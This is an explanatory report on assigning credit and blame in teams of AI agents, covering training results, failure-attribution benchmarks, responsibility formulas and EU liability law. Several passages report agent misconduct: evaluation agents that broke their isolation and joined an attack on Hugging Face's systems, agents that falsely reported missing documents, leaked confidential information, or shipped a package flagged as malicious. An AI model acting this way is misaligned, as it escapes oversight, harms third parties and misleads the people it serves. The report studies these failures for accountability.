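Suppose two of four runs succeed, so successful runs have an advantage of +1 and failed runs have −1. A helpful report in a failed run gets 0 instead of −1, and a harmful report in a successful run gets 0 instead of +1. The method keeps training from penalizing helpful reports or rewarding harmful ones, but it never rewards a helpful report in a failed run. If all four runs fail, every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from even the best report.

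The results on BrowseComp were:

| Training | Accuracy | Steps along the longest branch | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.5% | 403 | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| Orchestrator only | 70.4% | 422 | 27.4% | 11.2% |
| Both, shared reward | 71.0% | 323 | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| Both, LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 244 | 31.5% | 9.9% |

Accuracy was only 0.6 points lower with frozen subagents than with a shared reward, a difference well within chance, and both versions scored slightly below the starting model. LEAD-RL scored 3.1 points higher than the version with frozen subagents, so training both roles was noticeably better than freezing the subagents only when combined with individual credit. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.3 points. LEAD-RL's advantage over the frozen version is therefore fairly convincing, but its one-point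 gain over the starting model could be chance.

The difference in speed is much larger. Compared with the starting model, training both roles on a shared reward shortened the longest branch by 20%, and LEAD-RL shortened it by 39%, although neither method rewarded speed. With frozen subagents, the longest branch grew by 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that better reports save the orchestrator from searching again, but they didn't measure this directly.

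The test may be unfair to freezing. Wu and colleagues point out that if a developer trains a model as an orchestrator and then uses the updated model for the subagents too, the orchestrator is no longer working with the subagents it was trained with. Keeping the old model for the subagents avoids this. The frozen version in this test also lacked the bonuses for creating subagents and completing subtasks that the Kimi Team considered necessary.

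All three versions had the same data and execution budget, but LEAD-RL also had the judge. The judge's labels take extra computation and give the subagents information from a much larger model with access to the right answer. The shared reward uses the right answer too, but only to score the final result. Part of LEAD-RL's advantage may therefore come from this extra information, which a single agent could also get if the same judge labelled the steps of its search.

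Most of the improvement in teamwork came from fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning raised Ling-3-Flash's score with subagents from 58.0% to 72.5%, and reinforcement learning with individual credit then raised it to 73.5%. This team training also raised the model's score when working alone, from 59.0% to 66.5%. Wu and colleagues didn't train a model only to work alone. Such a model might score higher than 66.5%, which would reduce the team's seven-point lead.

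## Who is answerable when a team fails

Training spreads credit over thousands of runs, but accountability often concerns a single run that went wrong. Suppose one agent reads a patient's records, a second calculates a dose of medicine, a third checks it, and the dose harms the patient. The developer needs to know what to change so that it doesn't happen again, and the patient needs to find someone who will pay compensation. Meeting those needs may not require anyone to divide the blame. But if the agents belong to three companies, the companies have to divide it to settle how much each of them pays.

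### Finding the fault

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can do this detective work. They collected 184 failed runs from 127 teams in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts read the logs and named the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They looked for a decisive error, which is one whose correction would turn the failure into a success:

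$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1 \iff Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$$

Here $Z(\tau)$ is 1 if the run $\tau$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the same run with agent $i$'s action at step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts. The experts needed 84 hours in total, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

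The best results for language models were 53.5% at naming the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% at naming the step. Naming the agent is easier because a wrong step can still belong to the right agent (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). If a search agent is at fault and took 20 of a run's 50 steps, choosing any of those 20 identifies the right agent.

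Attribution was difficult partly because the logs in Who&When record what each agent wrote but not what it read. A checker that approves a wrong dose made a mistake if it was given the patient's weight, but if the handoff left out the weight, the fault probably lies earlier. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed from such logs. They built a dataset, TraceElephant, of 220 failed runs that includes every agent's inputs and a description of the system. When they hid this extra information, one method's accuracy fell from 66% to 54% in identifying the agent at fault and from 30% to 17% in identifying the step.

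Later methods have also become better at searching the logs. CoLFA, a method that Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, propose, starts from the final result and works backwards. It follows handoffs and any distinctive numbers or names that recur, so the model reads fewer steps and sees related ones together. The main results so far are:

| Failed runs and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
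| Who&When, best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| TraceElephant, full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full traces and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA, CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Progress on Who&When is somewhat smaller than it looks, because the 2025 study normally averaged results with and without the correct answer to the team's question, while Luo and colleagues always supplied it. On LongRCA, whose runs average 156 steps, they didn't supply the answer, and the predicted step was on average about 35 steps away from the right one. Rerunning the team from a suspected step, much as C3 does to estimate credit, added three points on TraceElephant, or about seven failures.

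A single agent's failures were no easier to attribute. TraceElephant includes 44 failures of SWE-Agent, a single-agent coding system, for which the task is to identify the module and step that went wrong. Accuracy was 63.6% for the module and 29.6% for the step, close to the results for the two teams in the dataset. The tasks were different and the sample is small, but having only one agent's trace to read evidently doesn't make a fault obvious to a language model.

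Even a method that names the wrong agent a third of the time can help with repairs, because a developer can combine its results from many failures. Suppose the record-reading agent causes 60 of 100 failures and the other two agents cause 20 each. If the method is right two thirds of the time and its errors are split evenly between the two wrong agents, it will name the record-reading agent about 47 times and the others about 27 times each. The developer will correctly look at the record-reading agent first. This fails if the method is biased, for example toward whichever agent acted last, because more failures then only make the wrong answer look more certain.

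Identifying the faulty step is also only the first part of fixing a failure. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether correcting the steps CoLFA identifies makes the runs succeed.

### Faults that belong to no single agent

Suppose the patient weighs 154 pounds, but the record gives the weight as 154 without a unit. The reader copies the number, the calculator assumes it is in kilograms, and the checker confirms the arithmetic. Every agent followed its instructions, but the dose is 2.2 times what it should be. The developer should change the team's design to require a unit in every handoff.

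*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that accidents can come from interactions between components that all work as designed. A method that has to name one agent will still name one in such a case, and its convention determines which. Who&When's rule picks the earliest decisive error, so it would probably select the reader. TraceElephant's rule passes over an early mistake if a later agent was supposed to catch it, so it would select the checker if checking units was part of the checker's role. *ASCon* (2026) allows several faulty agents, each with its own steps and types of failure, but it still assigns every fault to an agent.

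*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by type instead. It uses 14 types in three groups to classify failures in 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. About 44% of the failures are problems with the system's design, such as unclear roles and agents that don't stop when they should. About 32% arise between agents, for example when one doesn't ask another for clarification, and about 24% are failures to check the result. In case studies, changing the design while keeping the same model raised the success rate.

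These shares don't measure how often no agent was at fault. Repeating finished work counts as a design failure, for instance, although a better model might not do it. A language model also assigned the labels for the full set of runs. Still, the taxonomy can help a developer improve instructions, handoffs and final checks without deciding how much each agent contributed to a failure.

### Degrees of responsibility

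When people do want to compare the parts that several agents played, asking whether the harm would have happened without each one often gives an unhelpful answer. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made a difference, so by this test nobody caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by counting how many other things would have to change before one vote mattered. If the smallest such number is $k$, the voter's degree of responsibility is

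$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before a given voter's switch could change the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, no one else has to switch first, so each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1.

The same count works for a team. Suppose the calculator gets a dose wrong, two checkers approve it, and the system would have stopped it only if both had rejected it. Changing one checker's decision makes no difference unless the other's changes too, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. The calculator has a responsibility of 1, because a correct calculation would have prevented the harm by itself. If one rejection had been enough to stop the dose, each checker would also have a responsibility of 1.

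Blame also depends on what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected responsibility across the situations it considered possible before it acted. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of them has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

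Suppose a single checker could have stopped the dose by rejecting it. If the checker had good reason to think there was a 10% chance that the dose was wrong, its blame for approving it is 0.1. If the warning signs in its context should have led it to estimate 80%, its blame by that standard is 0.8. Chockler and Halpern note that courts may consider what someone should have known as well as what they did know. Under either standard, an investigator needs a record of what the checker read.

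People seem to judge group members in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research, describes experiments in which participants assigned responsibility to group members who had to count triangles. This model predicted the participants' judgments better than a simple test of whether each member made the difference.

But the numbers depend on how the investigator describes the events. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If the description includes only the throws and the broken bottle, each has a responsibility of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit, Billy's responsibility is 0 and Suzy's can be 1. Two companies that describe the same failed run at different levels of detail could likewise assign responsibility differently.

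Degrees of responsibility also can't be used as shares of a bill, because they don't add up to a fixed total. The winning voters' responsibilities sum to 6 in the 6–5 election and to about 1.8 in the 11–0 election. These degrees don't settle moral questions either, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions that were available.

### Why fair divisions conflict

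The Shapley value does add up to the total, but it can give an agent more blame for doing better work. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, start from the gap between the best score the agents could have reached together and the score they actually reached. They then ask how to divide that gap. An invented example shows the problem. A calculator can be careless or careful, and a checker can either make spot checks or redo every calculation, which is slow. The team's score, which counts both accuracy and speed, is:

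| | Checker makes spot checks | Checker redoes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator is careless | 0 | 4 |
| Calculator is careful | 10 | 5 |

If the calculator is careless and the checker makes only spot checks, the score is 0 and there are 10 points of blame to divide. The Shapley value averages what the checker could add by correcting its behaviour before the calculator does and after. If the checker goes first, it could raise the score from 0 to 4. If it goes second, the score is already 10, so it could add nothing. The checker's blame is the average, 2 points.

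If the checker instead redoes everything, the score rises to 4, which is the best the checker can do with a careless calculator. If the calculator became careful, the score would be 5, and the checker could then add another 5 by going back to spot checks. The checker's blame is the average of what it could add in each case, 0 and 5, so its blame rises to 2.5 even though it made the best choice available.

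Two other rules avoid this but have drawbacks. Marginal contribution, the counterpart of the difference reward, assigns each agent blame for what it could have added while the others stayed the same. Average participation, Triantafyllou and colleagues' own rule, takes what each possible group of agents could have added, splits it among the group's members, and averages the results, leaving out any agent that could never have made a difference.

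| Rule | Checker's blame, spot checks | Checker's blame, redoing everything | Total blame assigned, out of 10 | Total blame assigned, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | 2.5 | 10 | 6 |
| Marginal contribution | 4 | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| Average participation | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2.3 |

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that any rule that meets the Shapley value's basic conditions will sometimes give an agent more blame for improving the team's result. Those conditions are that the shares of blame add up to the whole loss, agents that contribute equally are blamed equally, and agents that never affect the result get no blame. Their average participation rule assigns less than the whole loss and only partly prevents this problem. Dividing the loss exactly therefore conflicts with giving agents a reliable incentive to do better, much as in Holmstrom's result about sharing a team's output.

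Marginal contribution can also assign no blame for a serious failure. In one of Triantafyllou and colleagues' simulations, four agents all chose the wrong action. When at least two of them had to change their actions at once to improve the result, no agent could have helped alone, so each received zero blame.

All of these calculations assume that the investigator knows how each agent behaves. In practice, the investigator has to estimate this from limited records. In the simulations, using the best estimate typically gave an agent too much blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues' cautious alternative is to calculate the lowest blame consistent with the evidence. An agent never gets more blame this way than it would with full knowledge, but it gets less as the records get worse. A company that kept poor logs would benefit from this unless it were penalized for keeping poor logs.

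### Compensation without a division

The patient doesn't have to do this arithmetic under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect without proof of negligence, and the maker of a defective component can be liable too. Under Article 12, companies liable for the same damage are liable jointly and severally, so the patient can claim the full amount from any one of them.

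Suppose the damage comes to €90,000 and the companies behind all three agents are liable. The patient can recover the full €90,000 from the calculator's company, which can then try to recover part of it from the other two. If those two are bankrupt, the calculator's company bears the loss instead of the patient. The companies may still need to divide the blame, but the patient doesn't have to wait for them. A mistake by someone else, such as a nurse who misread the screen, doesn't reduce what the companies owe the patient.

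The patient still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, which could be difficult with a team of language models. The directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A company with complete logs can therefore defend itself better.

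The directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a customer who loses money because a team of agents gave bad investment advice has to rely on contract law or national rules on negligence. It is also less clear how the directive applies when agents from different companies interact online for one transaction, because nobody has sold them as a single product.

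The EU's AI Act determines which companies must keep records and supervise the system, though it doesn't give the patient a right to compensation. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. For high-risk systems, the provider must manage risks, document the design and build in automatic logging. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider.

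These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Many agent teams will fall into neither group. For teams in either group, the Act places its duties on companies, not on individual agents.

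### One operator and hundreds of agents

An incident in July 2026 shows that the division among agents may matter little when they share an operator. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The *Brief independent investigation* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

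If any one of the 700 agents could have succeeded alone, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each a responsibility of 1/700. If the attack needed at least 350 of them, each has a responsibility of 1/351. These numbers are of little use. In either case, OpenAI's decision to run the evaluation has a responsibility of 1, because the attack would not have happened without it.

To hold OpenAI responsible, Hugging Face doesn't need to know which agents took part. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't help Hugging Face, because it is a company and the attack came before the directive applies, but a claim under other law would also be against OpenAI. Liability doesn't need to be divided among the agents either, because none of them has a separate owner.

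The logs matter a great deal for repair because investigators can use them to find out how the agents came to communicate and why so many joined in. But improving the isolation would restrict all 1,200 agents, including the roughly 500 that didn't take part. OpenAI's response was similarly broad. It paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

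More than one company can be answerable even when a team of agents has a single operator. The operator might buy a model from one company, tools from another and hosting from a third, and later try to recover its losses from them. That dispute concerns what each company promised and delivered, so the companies still may not need to work out what each agent contributed.

### Separate owners, payments and sanctions

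Agents with separate owners create harder problems, partly because no one can see the whole run. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents represented different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. Each agent had private documents, tools and instructions. The researchers found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Some agents reported that a document had not been provided when they had never contacted the agent that had it. An outsider can't tell such a mistake from a lie without inspecting what each agent had access to.

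A score for the joint result can hide an individual agent's failures. In one scenario, agents for a vendor and its customer negotiated compensation for an outage. They filed matching settlements of $24,000, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the outage, and its conduct scored 4 out of 10. Dividing credit for the settlement between the agents wouldn't reveal that one of them had harmed the vendor. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore recommend judging each agent separately against the instructions and interests of whoever it represents.

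Their evidence shows that these failures occur but doesn't establish how common they are. The scenarios were artificial, and the researchers relied heavily on automated analysis to label the runs, so they may have missed some failures. They also found that records could lose the link between an action and the person who authorised it. That link is often more useful than an estimate of contribution. In one software release, a security agent warned that a package was malicious and told the others to block it, but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway. If the contract between the owners makes such a warning binding, the log of that exchange is enough to show who broke the contract.

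Owners can therefore avoid many disputes by agreeing beforehand what each agent must receive, deliver and check. Each owner would log what its agent read and wrote, and both sides would confirm that their copies of every message match. In the case of the patient's weight, a contract that required units would make the reader's company liable for leaving them out. If the contract didn't mention units, the companies would need another rule, such as splitting liability equally or in proportion to their fees. Either rule would be easier to apply than calculating a Shapley value, which would require reruns with agents from all three companies.

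Estimating each company's contribution makes more sense when the companies work together often and payments depend on the results. They then have to choose which of the conflicting conditions to give up. If they mainly want to cover every loss, they can use the Shapley value, which divides the full amount. If they mainly want to encourage careful work, charging each company for its marginal contribution is better, but the charges may add up to more or less than the loss, so an insurer or a common fund has to absorb the difference.

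Sanctions need stronger evidence than repairs do. A developer who inspects the wrong agent loses some time, but a company fined for another's mistake is punished unjustly. Current methods are about two-thirds accurate on TraceElephant, and at that accuracy, fines based only on their results would hit the wrong party about a third of the time. A person should at least examine the full traces before imposing a fine, and even experts with full traces often disagree at first about which step was decisive.
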